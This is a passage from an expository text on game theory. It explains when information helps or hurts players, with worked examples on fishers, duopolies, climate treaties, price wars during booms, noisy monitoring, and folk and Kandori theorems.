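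In the version above, fisher 1 gained 0.2 by openly learning where the fish were. Suppose every payoff of 3 in that game rises to 4 and everything else stays the same, including the 60% chance that the fish are in the north.

| Who learns where the fish are | Fisher 1 earns | Fisher 2 earns | Value to fisher 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.2 | 5.2 | |
| Both | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Fisher 1, openly | 5.0 | 4.4 | −0.2 |
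| Fisher 1, secretly | 6.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |

As before, both fishers go north if neither is informed, and fisher 2 goes south if fisher 1 is openly informed. Fisher 1 then earns 5 every time, either alone in the north or with fisher 2 in the south. That is less than the 5.2 fisher 1 earns when neither is informed.

Teneketzis and Castanon note that if the informed player loses in this family of games, the uninformed player can't gain, as long as both started with the same beliefs. This holds in the table because the informed fisher loses only if each fisher earned more than 5 before, and the uninformed fisher never averages more than 5.

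That protection disappears when the players disagree about the odds. Suppose the true odds are even, but fisher 1 thinks the fish are probably in the north and fisher 2 thinks they are probably in the south. Each payoff of 5 is now 4.5. Without information, fisher 1 goes north and earns 2.25 on average, while fisher 2 goes south and earns 5. If fisher 2 openly learns where the fish are, and fisher 1 isn't too confident that they are in the north, fisher 1 switches to the south. Fisher 2's earnings fall to 4.5, and fisher 1's rise to 4.25.

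In a simpler game, an informed player can reveal what they know by acting on it. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) describes the game and credits it to Scarsini and colleagues. A dealer draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 names a colour aloud, and then player 2 does. If they name the same colour, each receives $2, whether or not they are right. If they name different colours, the one who is right receives $6 and the other nothing. The paper compares the case where neither player has seen the card with the case where both have. The other rows below follow from the same rules.

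| Who has seen the card | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $3 | $3 |
| Both | $2 | $2 |
| Player 1, openly | $2 | $2 |
| Player 1, secretly | $6 | $0 |
| Player 2 | $1 | $4 |

When neither player has seen the card, player 2 names the colour that player 1 didn't, and each has an even chance of $6. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and share the smaller prize. The same happens if only player 1 has seen the card and player 2 knows this, because player 2 copies player 1. Bluffing doesn't help player 1, because if player 2 ever contradicted player 1, player 1 would do better by naming the true colour, and then player 2 would do better by copying. Seeing the card therefore costs player 1 a dollar on average if player 2 knows about it, and earns player 1 three dollars on average if player 2 doesn't.

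*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) gives a case in which seeing a rival's move hurts a firm. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, the price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If one firm chooses first and the other watches, the leader can produce 6 units, knowing that the follower's best reply is then only 3. The leader earns 18 and the follower 9.

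The follower would like to promise to produce 4 units whatever it saw, but it would not keep the promise once the leader had produced 6. The fishers face a similar problem in state P, where a player can't credibly ignore what they know. Here, though, the firms know the state of the market perfectly, and the follower loses from seeing the leader's output because the leader can exploit being watched.

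### Help for both players, or for one at the other's expense

Many of these examples depend on a few chosen numbers, but *Informational Properties of the Nash Solutions of Two Stochastic Nonzero-Sum Games* (Basar and Ho, 1974) proves results for two families of games that are common in engineering and economics. Each player in these games sees the state with some random error, and better information means a smaller error variance. The paper also proves that every game in these families has exactly one equilibrium, so it is clear which outcomes to compare.

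In their first family, two players work to correct the same error. Imagine that a shared net has drifted a distance x from its mark, and that two boats pull it by amounts u and v. Fisher 1 bears the cost

c₁(x + u + v)² + d₁u²,

where the first term is the damage from any drift that remains and the second is fisher 1's own fuel. Fisher 2's cost has the same form, with v in place of u in the fuel term. With all four constants equal to 1, and a drift that averages zero with a variance of 1, the expected costs are as follows.

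| Who knows the drift | Fisher 1's cost | Fisher 2's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only fisher 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.22 |

If only fisher 1 knows the drift, fisher 1 pulls the net halfway back and pays for the fuel, while fisher 2 benefits from the smaller drift without paying. If both know the drift, each pulls the net a third of the way back. Basar and Ho proved that better information for either player always lowers both players' costs in this family of games. When the players have the same costs and equally good information, a small improvement in one player's information helps the other player more than the one who receives it. Basar and Ho called this the "odd couple" effect.

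Their second family consists of duopolies, in which two firms sell the same product and are unsure how strong demand is. The price is α − β(q + r), where α is the strength of demand and q and r are the firms' outputs. Better information for one firm raises its own expected profit and lowers its rival's. When demand is strong, a well-informed firm produces more, which lowers the price just when its rival has the most to sell.

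With β = 1, production costs of q² and r², and a demand variance of 1, a firm that alone learns the strength of demand gains 0.125 in expected profit. If its rival then learns it too, the first firm's gain falls to 0.08 and the rival's rises from 0 to 0.08, so both firms are still better off than if neither had known. A firm with no information loses nothing when its rival learns, because it sells the same amount every season and the high and low prices average out.

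Basar and Ho compared the first family to teams and the duopolies to zero-sum games. Neither comparison is exact, as the shared gain of 0.08 shows. But the contrast between the two families explains why there are so few general rules about information in games. Both are quadratic games with normally distributed errors, yet one player's knowledge has opposite effects on the other player in the two families.

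*Characterizing Social Value of Information* (Ui and Yoshizawa, 2013) extends this kind of analysis to the welfare effects of public and private signals in symmetric quadratic games, which it sorts into eight types. In one type, more information of either kind always raises welfare. In another, only public information can lower it. An analyst can work out a game's type from its payoffs, but not from knowing only that the players' interests are mixed.

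### News that arrives before a bargain

Information can also hurt by arriving too early. Suppose fisher 1 has fixed gear at the north bank and fisher 2 at the south bank, and the fish are equally likely to come to either. The fisher at the bank where the fish come catches 16, and the other catches nothing. Both dislike risk, and each values a catch at its square root.

If the two agree in advance to split the catch, each gets 8 for certain, which is worth √8, or about 2.83. Without an agreement, each has an even chance of 16 or nothing, which is worth 2 on average. So both will sign the agreement if neither knows where the fish are heading.

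Now suppose that the harbour radio broadcasts a reliable forecast before they sign. The fisher who is about to be lucky refuses to share, so the agreement fails. Each fisher's expected utility before the broadcast falls from 2.83 to 2, the utility of a certain catch of 4. The fishers lose their insurance, and the total catch is still 16.

Jack Hirshleifer described this problem in 1971, and economists now call it the Hirshleifer effect. It also arises if only fisher 1 hears the forecast and fisher 2 knows this. Fisher 1 will then offer to share only when the fish are heading south, so fisher 2 should refuse every offer. The same forecast would do no harm if it arrived after both had signed an enforceable contract.

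According to Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003), later economists generalised Hirshleifer's examples. Schlee showed in 2001 that public information has negative value in any risk-sharing economy of this kind that behaves as if it had a single representative consumer. By contrast, Einy and his co-authors can easily find whole classes of industries with a few competing firms in which public information has positive value.

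The difference depends largely on whether anyone can use the news to produce more. If the fishers could move their gear after hearing the forecast and catch 12 each at the right bank, each would value the result at about 3.46, more than the 2.83 they could get from insurance.

The economists Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph modeled climate treaties that countries are free to join or leave. They found that total welfare is generally lower when countries learn about the damage from emissions before signing.

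Suppose there are 20 identical countries. A country that pollutes gains 1 for itself and does damage γ to every country, including itself. The members of a treaty decide together whether to stop polluting. If n members stop, each gives up 1 and avoids damage of nγ, so stopping is worthwhile for them only if n is at least 1/γ.

The treaty settles at the smallest size that meets this condition. In a larger treaty, a member could leave and start polluting while the others carried on without it. In the smallest workable treaty, a departure would make the others start polluting too, so no member gains by leaving. The world's total gain from a treaty with n members is n(20γ − 1).

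Now suppose that γ is equally likely to be 1/15 or 1/3, so that it averages 1/5.

| What countries know when they sign | Members | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Damage is low (γ = 1/15) | 15 | 5 |
| Damage is high (γ = 1/3) | 3 | 17 |
| Only the average (γ = 1/5) | 5 | 15 |

The expected gain is 11 if countries learn γ before they sign and 15 if they never learn it. Learning raises the average membership from 5 to 9, but the extra members join when the damage is low, so their restraint does little good. When the damage is high, three countries are enough to make a treaty worthwhile for its members, and the other 17 keep polluting. Participation would therefore be a misleading measure of success here, as the cooperation rate was in the P/H game with private tips.

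In the treaty model and the fishers' insurance, unlike in the duopolies, the parties sign an agreement before they act, and the agreement does more good on average if they sign it before the news arrives. But the countries in the treaty model are identical and all learn the same thing, so the news doesn't divide them into winners and losers as the harbour forecast does. Instead, it changes how many countries are needed to hold the treaty together.

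### Information that crowds out other information

Free information may also hurt a player by leading someone who knows more to reveal less. Whitmeyer's *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) studies a player, the receiver, who can't see the state and must make a decision after seeing a message chosen by an informed sender. Whitmeyer asks whether the receiver gains, on average, from a free public experiment run before the sender chooses the message.

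The experiment has two effects. It tells the receiver something directly, which is good. It also changes the beliefs with which the two players enter the game, and at the new beliefs even the receiver's favourite equilibrium may reveal much less. Whitmeyer found when the direct benefit is sure to win. In "simple" games, where the receiver cares about a message only for the information in it, the experiment can never hurt if there are only two states. It also can't hurt if the receiver has only two possible actions and at least one of these further conditions is met:

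- there are at most three states;
- the sender has at most two messages;
- talk is cheap, meaning that the sender doesn't care which message is sent except for its effect on the receiver.

Beyond these limits, Whitmeyer gives examples in which the receiver would prefer less information. If the receiver's payoff depends on the message itself, such an example needs only two states, two messages and two actions. In a familiar setting, a worker studies partly to prove their ability to an employer. If studying also makes the worker more productive, a free test of ability could hurt the employer, because able workers would no longer need to study to prove themselves.

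These results assume that the receiver gets the best equilibrium available both with and without the experiment. So, as in the P/H game, information can do harm even when the players never settle on a worse equilibrium than they have to.

An informed outsider, such as the maven of Kamien and colleagues, can also exploit such games. Suppose a maven openly offers to tell each fisher in the P/H game the state for a fee of 0.4. Buying gains a fisher 0.5 before the fee, whatever the neighbour does, so both buy, and each ends up with 1.6. If each instead paid the maven 1 to say nothing, each would end up with 2.

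Overfishing is the best reply to overfishing in both states, so no message about the state can make mutual restraint the only equilibrium. A well-meaning maven can keep mutual restraint an equilibrium by staying silent, but can't make the fishers choose it.

### How common is the harm?

Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost every game, some small change to a player's signal gives that player less information and a higher expected payoff. They also give the conditions under which one small change can do this for all players at once.

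To get this result, they describe a signal by a list of numbers θ, the probabilities of each reading in each state. They then compare two functions of θ. One is V(θ), the player's expected payoff in equilibrium. The other is f(θ), a measure of how much information the signal carries. For a small change δθ, the marginal value of information is

⟨grad V, δθ⟩ / ⟨grad f, δθ⟩,

which is the change in payoff divided by the change in information. The gradient of each function points in the direction in which it rises fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some change to θ moves up one slope and down the other, so payoff rises while information falls. When a signal has two or more numbers that can vary freely, the gradients will line up exactly only by coincidence.

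Their usual measure of information is mutual information, the average of log[p(state | reading) / p(state)] over all states and readings. It puts every signal on a single scale, whereas Blackwell's ranking leaves many pairs unranked. The theorem therefore applies even to zero-sum games and to a fisher working alone, where more information in Blackwell's sense can't hurt.

For example, sounder A from the earlier comparison, which never misses a depleted stock, carries about 0.31 bits of information. It was worth 0.25 to a lone fisher who stood to gain 1 from a plentiful stock and lose 10 from a depleted one. Another sounder never reads "low" over a plentiful stock, and reads "low" 60% of the time over a depleted one. It carries more information, about 0.40 bits, but is worth nothing to the fisher, because a "high" reading is still too risky to act on. The fisher is therefore right to prefer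 sounder A. This isn't harm from knowing too much, because the second sounder can only confirm that a stock is depleted, and the fisher needs to know when it is plentiful.

The theorem therefore depends on being free to change the signal in any direction, as Bertschinger and colleagues make clear. It doesn't show that adding noise to a signal would help somebody in almost every game. Garbling a signal never helps a lone fisher. In games with several players, whether it helps anyone depends on the payoffs, as in the two families of games that Basar and Ho studied.

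Bertschinger and colleagues let the follower see the leader's output through a noisy channel and calculated the marginal value of information for both firms. Depending on the starting noise level, a little more information could help both firms, hurt both, or help either one at the expense of the other.

Buying slightly better information can hurt even someone who acts alone. Bagh and Kusunose (2019), in *On the Economic Value of Signals*, give conditions under which a signal's value rises increasingly fast as a decision-maker puts more into producing it. The lone fisher's choice between two banks follows this pattern. A sounder was worth nothing until its accuracy passed 60%, and each further point of accuracy was then worth the same amount. If accuracy costs money from the start, buying a little is worse than buying none. The loss comes from paying for information that is too weak to use,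 and Bagh and Kusunose do not show that free information hurts anyone.

Studying small changes in a signal can also mislead when a game has several equilibria. Bertschinger and colleagues follow one equilibrium at a time as the signal changes, which is sensible for a regulator who can see how people are behaving now. Suppose the two fishers in the P/H game are following private tips that are wrong one time in five. Making both tips slightly more accurate would raise their earnings a little above 1.76. Making the tips much less accurate would let them return to holding back in every season and earn 3 each, but a study of small changes around their present behaviour would miss this.

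## Repeated games in which the state is known or hidden

In the game with the outside buyer, fishers who saw the state were worse off because nothing stopped them from overfishing when the buyer came. Players who meet repeatedly can deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating. If they know the state, they can adapt their actions to it, which makes cooperation worth more. But they can also see when cheating pays most, so the threat has to outweigh the strongest temptation, not just the average one.

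### A boom and a slump

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. In each round both name a price, and buyers go to the cheaper firm or split evenly if the prices are equal. No buyer will pay more than 1. Each round is equally likely to be a boom, with eight buyers, or a slump, with four, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

If both firms charge 1, each earns 4 in a boom and 2 in a slump, or 3 on average. A firm that charges slightly less takes all the buyers and almost doubles its earnings for that round. After that, both firms charge 0 forever and earn nothing. This threat is credible because neither firm can gain by raising its price alone.

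A cheat gives up an average of 3 in every later round, which is worth 3(δ + δ² + …) = 3δ/(1 − δ). If the firms see the state before they set prices, they are most tempted in a boom, when cheating gains 4. They can cooperate fully only if

3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 4/7 ≈ 0.571.

Firms that can't see the state gain 3 on average by cheating, so they need only

3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/2.

If δ is between 1/2 and 4/7, firms that see the state can still cooperate in part, by charging less in booms. If each firm then earns x in a boom, a firm that undercuts gains x but loses an average of (x + 2)/2 in each later round. When δ is 0.55, δ/(1 − δ) is 11/9, so the largest x the firms can sustain solves x = (11/9)(x + 2)/2. This gives x = 22/7, or about 3.14, and a boom price of about 0.79.

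| Discount factor | Boom earnings, state seen | Average, state seen | Average, state hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.52 | 2.36 | 2.18 | 3.00 |
| 0.55 | 3.14 | 2.57 | 3.00 |
| 4/7 or more | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The damage is worse if the firms can charge only 1 or 0. At 0.55 they can't cooperate in booms, so they could earn at most 2 in each slump, an average of 1 per round. A firm that cheats in a slump gains 2 and loses future profits worth only about 1.22. Cooperation therefore fails in slumps too, and both firms earn nothing. Firms that couldn't see the state would cooperate in every round.

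### When the right price depends on the state

In this example, a price of 1 suits both booms and slumps, so the firms don't need to know which they are in. Suppose instead that there are always four buyers, who will pay up to 2 in a boom and up to 1 in a slump. Firms that see the state can earn the same as before. Firms that don't can charge 1 and earn 2 in every round, or charge 2 and earn 4 in booms and nothing in slumps. Either way they average 2. At a discount factor of 0.55, firms that see the state average 2.57, and they earn more than firms that don't at every discount factor above 1/2.

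Seeing the state can also reduce the patience that cooperation requires. When the fishers whose fish sometimes migrate can't tell which season they are in, they need a δ of at least 2/3 to sustain restraint in every season. If they can see that the fish are leaving, they need a δ of only 1/2, because they no longer have to resist temptation in seasons when restraint achieves nothing, and the future they would lose by cheating is worth more.

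Many markets combine both effects. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (Wang and Ye, 2026) studies two firms whose buyers demand θ − p units at price p, where θ is 10 in a boom and 6 in a slump. The best joint price is 5 in a boom, 3 in a slump, and 4 if the firms don't know the state. An intermediary sees demand and decides what to tell the firms. The table gives the highest joint profits that the paper's formulas allow.

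| Discount factor | Firms told nothing | Firms told the state | Firms told of only some slumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.55 | 16.0 | 11.6 | 16.5 |
| 0.60 | 16.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |

Knowing the state starts to help the firms once the discount factor δ exceeds about 0.59. It lets them fit prices to demand, which adds at most 1 to joint profit, but it also increases the temptation to deviate, which can reduce joint profit by 7.

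In the last column the intermediary always reports a boom as a boom, but it reports some slumps as booms too. At 0.55 the best policy misreports about a third of slumps. A firm that hears "boom" then expects a θ of about 9 instead of 10, so undercutting looks less attractive. Both firms charge about 4.5, which in a misreported slump is well above the 3 that a monopolist would charge. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, show that hiding the differences among the most tempting states in this way is the most profitable policy for colluding firms. (The payoffs here are the firms' own, and buyers would usually prefer the cooperation to fail. Wang and Ye also simulated simple learning algorithms, which reversed the order of the first two columns.)

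### Price wars during booms

The boom and slump example is a small version of the model in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986). Any number of firms compete on price, and all of them see demand before setting their prices. Demand is independent across rounds, so the threat of punishment is the same size in every round, while the gain from cheating grows with demand. Firms charge the monopoly price when demand is below a cutoff. Above it, they have to hold their profits constant to remove the temptation to cheat, so the price falls as demand rises.

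The firms lower their prices so that no one will cheat, not to punish anyone for cheating. Rotemberg and Saloner called these low prices price wars, and pointed to cement, cars and nineteenth-century American railroads as industries that fit the pattern.

The result depends on cheating being more tempting in a boom, which isn't always true. The working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), gives a counterexample in which firms choose quantities instead of prices. A firm that produces more than agreed lowers the price of everything it was already selling, and it can lose more revenue this way in a boom because it was selling more. For one kind of demand curve, cheating is therefore most tempting when demand is low. With linear demand and costs, it is still most tempting when demand is high.

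Rising production costs also weaken the effect. In a numerical example with five firms, the price first rises with demand, then falls, then rises again. At very high demand, a firm that cheats no longer wants to serve the whole market, because the last units would cost more to make than they sell for.

Real booms usually last more than one round. In *Correlated Demand Shocks and Price Wars During Booms*, Kandori (1991) reexamined the model with demand correlated over time and found that prices still move against demand if the discount factor and the number of firms satisfy a certain relationship. The table below shows how correlation changes the boom and slump example. Firms that can't see the current state still learn it after each round from their own sales.

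| Chance that the next round is in the same state | δ needed, state seen before pricing | δ needed, state learned afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.590 | 0.575 |
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.522 | 0.519 |

When booms tend to last, a firm that cheats in one gives up more, because the next few rounds will probably be good too. This makes cooperation easier for firms that see the state. But with a 0.9 chance of staying in the same state and a δ of 0.51, they would still have to cut their boom earnings from 4 to about 2.6.

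Correlation between states across rounds also makes it harder to hide the current state from firms. If states last, or reliably alternate, firms can largely infer the current state from the previous round. Hiding the state therefore makes the most difference when each round's state is independent of the last.

### When only one firm sees the state

In this example, rounds are again independent and the discount factor is again 0.55. Firm 1 sees the state, and firm 2 knows this. If they always charge the same price and share the buyers equally, firm 1 will cheat in the first boom, because it gains 4 and loses future profits worth only 3.67. Charging a lower price in both states doesn't help, because it reduces the gain and the loss by the same proportion.

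They can solve this by dividing the market unevenly. If firm 1 gets 53% of the buyers, it has less to gain by taking the rest and more to lose afterwards. Firm 2 has more to gain by cheating, but it can't see the state and so can't time its cheating, so it will also keep to the agreement. Firm 1 then earns 3.18 on average and firm 2 2.82. Their total is 6, the same as if neither could see the state, and more than the 5.14 they would earn if both could.

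If firm 1 saw the state secretly, firm 2 would have no reason to offer it a larger share. The firms would split the market equally until the first boom, when firm 1 would cheat. Firm 1 would gain only about 0.33 more than if it kept cooperating, while firm 2 would lose everything it expected to earn from then on.

Each firm may also have its own partial information about demand. In a model by Gerlach, colluding firms gain nothing from talking only when demand is low, but talking when demand is high lets them coordinate prices and avoid price wars.

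### Forecasts of future rounds

Players sometimes know the current state but not the next one. A forecast of the next state changes how much they stand to lose by cheating today, but it doesn't help them choose today's action if their actions can't affect what comes next.

Suppose that the two firms always see the current state, and δ is 0.58. This is enough for full cooperation, since a firm that cheats loses a future worth 4.14 and gains at most 4. Now suppose that in each round they also get a perfect forecast of the next state. If they know that a slump will follow a boom, the future is worth less, and they can sustain earnings of only about 3.45 in that boom. If they know that another boom will follow, the future is worth about 4.46, but they already earn the maximum of 4, so the extra deterrence doesn't raise their earnings. Their average earnings fall from 3 to about 2.86. To cooperate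 fully with the forecast, they would need a δ of about 0.606.

*Public information in Markov games* (Kloosterman, 2015) studies games in which the state changes by chance, whatever the players do, and everyone sees the same signal about future states. It proves that if payoffs satisfy a curvature condition, then at any given discount factor, making the signals more informative in Blackwell's sense can shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs but never add to it.

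In this example, the earnings that firms can sustain in a boom rise with the size of the threat until they reach 4, and then stay there. The graph of these earnings against the threat is therefore concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. A forecast makes the threat larger in some rounds and smaller in others without changing its average. Because the graph is concave, this spread can't raise the average earnings that firms can sustain. For the lone fisher with a sounder, the value of a belief was convex, so spreading out beliefs could only help. If δ is 0.55, the threat stays below 4 even when the firms expect another boom, so they are on the straight part of the graph and the forecast doesn't lower their average earnings.

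Kloosterman's main result covers strongly symmetric equilibria, in which all players do the same thing after every history, so it excludes arrangements such as a 53–47 split of the market. A stricter curvature condition extends the result to all subgame perfect equilibria, in which no player would want to abandon the plan after any history, even one that following the plan would never produce. When the original condition fails, less informative signals can still allow higher payoffs, but only at some discount factors.

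The theorem leaves out the main benefit of information. If players had to choose their actions before learning the current state, a better signal could help them choose well, as it did when buyers would pay more in a boom. The theorem also applies only to signals about states. For signals about hidden actions, Kim and Obara (2025) prove in *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* that better public signals enlarge the set of equilibrium payoffs when players are very patient.

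### How much patience is enough

With two firms and equally likely states, seeing the state changes what the firms can earn only if their discount factor δ is between 1/2 and 4/7. A firm that discounts the future at 10% a year has a δ of about 0.91 if it can react to a rival only once a year, and about 0.998 if it can react every week. So in this simplest version of the example, seeing the state harms only firms that are very impatient or very slow to react. The harm is a greater concern in other versions.

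| Version of the example | δ needed, state hidden | δ needed, state seen |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Ten firms, each earning 4 or 2 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Booms one round in ten, with ten times a slump's earnings | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Punishment lasts three rounds | 0.54 | 0.65 |

With ten firms, a firm that cheats earns ten times as much, so firms must be far more patient to cooperate, whether or not they see the state. Firms that could react only once a year would be patient enough to cooperate fully if the state was hidden, but not if they could see it. Rare, very large booms harm cooperation most, because they make cheating very tempting but add little to average future profits.

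The last row matters because endless punishment is implausible. Neely (2014), in *Sharing Information Without Regret in Managed Stochastic Games*, argues that people adapt to what happens and won't punish someone for the rest of their lives. Rotemberg and Saloner also conceded that infinitely long punishments are unconvincing in an industry whose members change. With shorter punishments, firms need more patience in both cases, but the increase is larger for firms that see the state.

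In each version, enough patience removes the harm. This is an instance of the folk theorem, the result that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to if that player responds as well as possible.

Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved a version of the folk theorem for games whose state changes. These games pose a difficulty that ordinary repeated games don't, because a player who cheats may also change the state, and with it how the others can respond. Yamamoto (2019) explains in *Stochastic games with hidden states* that the theorem requires the players' long-run possibilities to be independent of the starting state. The feasible payoffs meet this condition if the players can together move the game from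 any state to any other.

The two fishers' bay meets these requirements if they can see the stock. Mutual restraint keeps the stock plentiful five seasons in six and earns each fisher 2.75 on average. Either fisher can deplete the stock and prevent it from recovering, which holds the other to 0.5 in the long run, whatever state they start in. Patient fishers can therefore sustain restraint. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) extends Dutta's theorem to noisy public signals about actions, but only for games in which no single player can trap the game in one state, as either fisher can here.

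Yamamoto extended the theorem to hidden states. Players see each other's actions and a noisy public signal, so they all hold the same belief about the state. Yamamoto treats this shared belief as the state of a new game in which everyone can see the state. This avoids the endless beliefs about beliefs that arise when players receive private signals.

The new game has infinitely many states, because a belief can be any probability. Players may never return to exactly the same belief, so Dutta's condition fails. Yamamoto first shows that the theorem still holds if every signal and every next state is always possible, whatever the players do. Under that assumption, the initial belief stops mattering to patient players.

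In Dutta's proof, the other players punish a cheat for a fixed number of rounds. With infinitely many beliefs, such a punishment might leave the cheat with much more than the minimax payoff. Yamamoto's players instead hold a public lottery after each round, which continues the punishment with probability p. The punished player is in the same position as one in an endless game with discount factor pδ, so the others can use the harshest strategy for that game. They can then reward themselves for carrying it out.

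Yamamoto gives a fishery as an example of a game that breaks the first assumption. Fishers can't count the fish in a gulf, but they know that the stock can't be at its highest level after a very large catch. Yamamoto replaces the assumption with weaker ones about which states the players can rule out. For the feasible payoffs, the players must be able to move from any list of still-possible states to any other, apart from lists that can't last. The fishery meets this condition. Yamamoto (2017), in *We Can Cooperate Even When the Monitoring Structure Will Never Be Known*, also studied games in which both states and actions are hidden.

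Dutta's and Yamamoto's theorems together show that the best equilibrium for very patient players comes close to the best feasible plan, whether the state is visible or hidden. Neither author compares the two cases, but the best plan with a visible state is at least as good as the best plan with a hidden one, as with the lone fisher. So with enough patience, seeing the state no longer harms the best equilibrium, and players still benefit from fitting their actions to conditions. In the market where buyers pay more in a boom, patient firms earn 3 each if they see the state and 2 if they don't.

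Seeing the state can also change how severely patient players can punish each other. If the players in Lehrer and Rosenberg's zero-sum game played it repeatedly, with a new state drawn each round, player 2 could punish player 1 more severely when both saw the state than when neither did. In other games, seeing the state makes the harshest possible punishment milder.

These conclusions depend on the players being able to recover from whatever happens. If overfishing a low stock could wipe it out, the fishers' long-run prospects would depend on the stock they started with, however patient they were. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (Renault and Ziliotto, 2014) includes an example with several states that the players can never leave. Yamamoto's theorem does not cover such games.

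Players may also be patient between rounds even when states last too long for them to care much about the next one. A firm that sets prices every day has a δ very close to 1, yet a three-year slump can take up much of the future it cares about. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, prove a folk theorem for games in which rounds become shorter but states change no more often in calendar time. The current state still affects what firms can expect to earn. But a firm that cheats in a boom gains only one day's extra sales before its rivals respond, so firms that react quickly can avoid cheating even if they care little about the distant future.

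## Repeated games in which past moves are seen through noise

The firms in the boom and slump example never have to carry out their threats, because everyone can see that nobody has cheated. Players who see past moves only through noise sometimes punish each other by mistake, so less noise should help them. Michihiro Kandori proved in 1992 that less noise can't reduce what players can achieve if the signal is public and they act only on what everyone has seen. Outside those conditions, a clearer view of past moves can make cooperation harder.

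### Price wars that nobody caused

In a model that Edward Green and Robert Porter published in 1984, firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price. A low price might mean that a rival produced too much or that demand was weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all produce more for a fixed number of rounds and then return to cooperating.

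No firm cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm knows it. They still fight a price war whenever demand is weak enough, because otherwise a firm could cheat and blame weak demand. These wars start when demand is unexpectedly low, whereas in Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms cut prices in booms.

Suppose the two fishers play the original prisoner's dilemma and see only the market price of fish. The price is low one season in ten if both hold back, and nine seasons in ten if at least one overfishes. Assume a season's earnings depend too much on luck to reveal anything more. The fishers agree to hold back until the price is low, then overfish for one season and start again.

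If δ is 0.9, each fisher earns about 2.83 on average instead of 3. A fisher who cheats gains 1 but raises the chance of a war from 0.1 to 0.9. A war costs each fisher about 1.65, so the added risk costs the cheater about 1.32, more than the gain from cheating. If they overfished forever after the first low price, each would earn about 2.05 on average.

They can do slightly better by using a public lottery to make the expected punishment just large enough to deter cheating. If the price is a wrong signal with probability η, cheating raises the chance of a low price by 1 − 2η, so a low price must bring each fisher an expected loss of 1/(1 − 2η). Honest fishers still see a low price with probability η, so they lose η/(1 − 2η) per season on average. Kim and Obara give the same formula, multiplied by the gain from cheating, for any prisoner's dilemma with this kind of signal.

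| Chance that the price misleads | Cost of mistaken wars | Each fisher earns | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 2.88 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | Too high | 1.00 | Cooperation fails |

Being more patient than the last column requires doesn't reduce the loss. The fishers can't tell from the price which of them cheated, so they have to punish both boats, and every mistake reduces their joint earnings. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) describes the same problem for two firms that see only whether the market price is high or low.

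If the two fishers had noisy records of each boat's catch, they could make the one whose catch looked too large give the other part of his next catch. A mistake would then move earnings from one fisher to the other without reducing the total. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved in 1994 that the folk theorem holds when players can use signals to distinguish one player's deviations from another's.

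Less patient players need better monitoring. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a limit on how strong players' incentives can be, given their patience, the precision of monitoring and how much their payoffs vary in equilibrium. A similar limit can apply to large groups. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that cooperation is impossible if the most information that monitoring can carry, divided by the number of players, is much smaller than the players' discount rate.

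Private noise also makes it hard for players to start a punishment together, because a fisher who gets a bad report about the neighbour may not know whether the neighbour also got one. *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) gives conditions under which players with private signals can come close to full efficiency if they talk, but not if they stay silent. Their messages don't directly affect payoffs and don't have to be true.

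### Kandori's theorem

Kandori's theorem compares two public signals about past actions, with the discount factor held fixed. If one signal is more informative in Blackwell's sense, players can use it to sustain every equilibrium payoff that they can sustain with the other.

Suppose the price misleads the fishers 10% of the time, and they want to reproduce an equilibrium from a market where it misled them 20% of the time. They can hold a public lottery each season that reverses the reading with probability 1/8. The reading after the lottery is wrong with probability 0.1 × 7/8 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.2, so they can follow the old plan exactly. A fisher gains nothing by looking at the original reading, because it is only evidence about last season's fishing, and the neighbour's next move depends on the reading after the lottery.

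The proof that Kim and Obara outline uses the payoffs that players expect after each reading. Let w(y) be the payoffs that follow reading y of the noisier signal, and let φ(y | y′) be the probability that garbling turns reading y′ of the clearer signal into y. The players replace w with

w′(y′) = Σ φ(y | y′) w(y),

where the sum runs over all readings y. Every action then leads to the same expected future as before, so cheating is no more attractive. Each w′(y′) is an average of equilibrium payoffs, and the players can achieve any such average by using a public lottery to choose between equilibria.

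For this to work, players must base their actions only on signals everyone has seen. The clearer signal must also arrive at the same time as the noisier one and leave the expected payoff from each action unchanged. Kandori's version used continuous signals, which make the lottery unnecessary.

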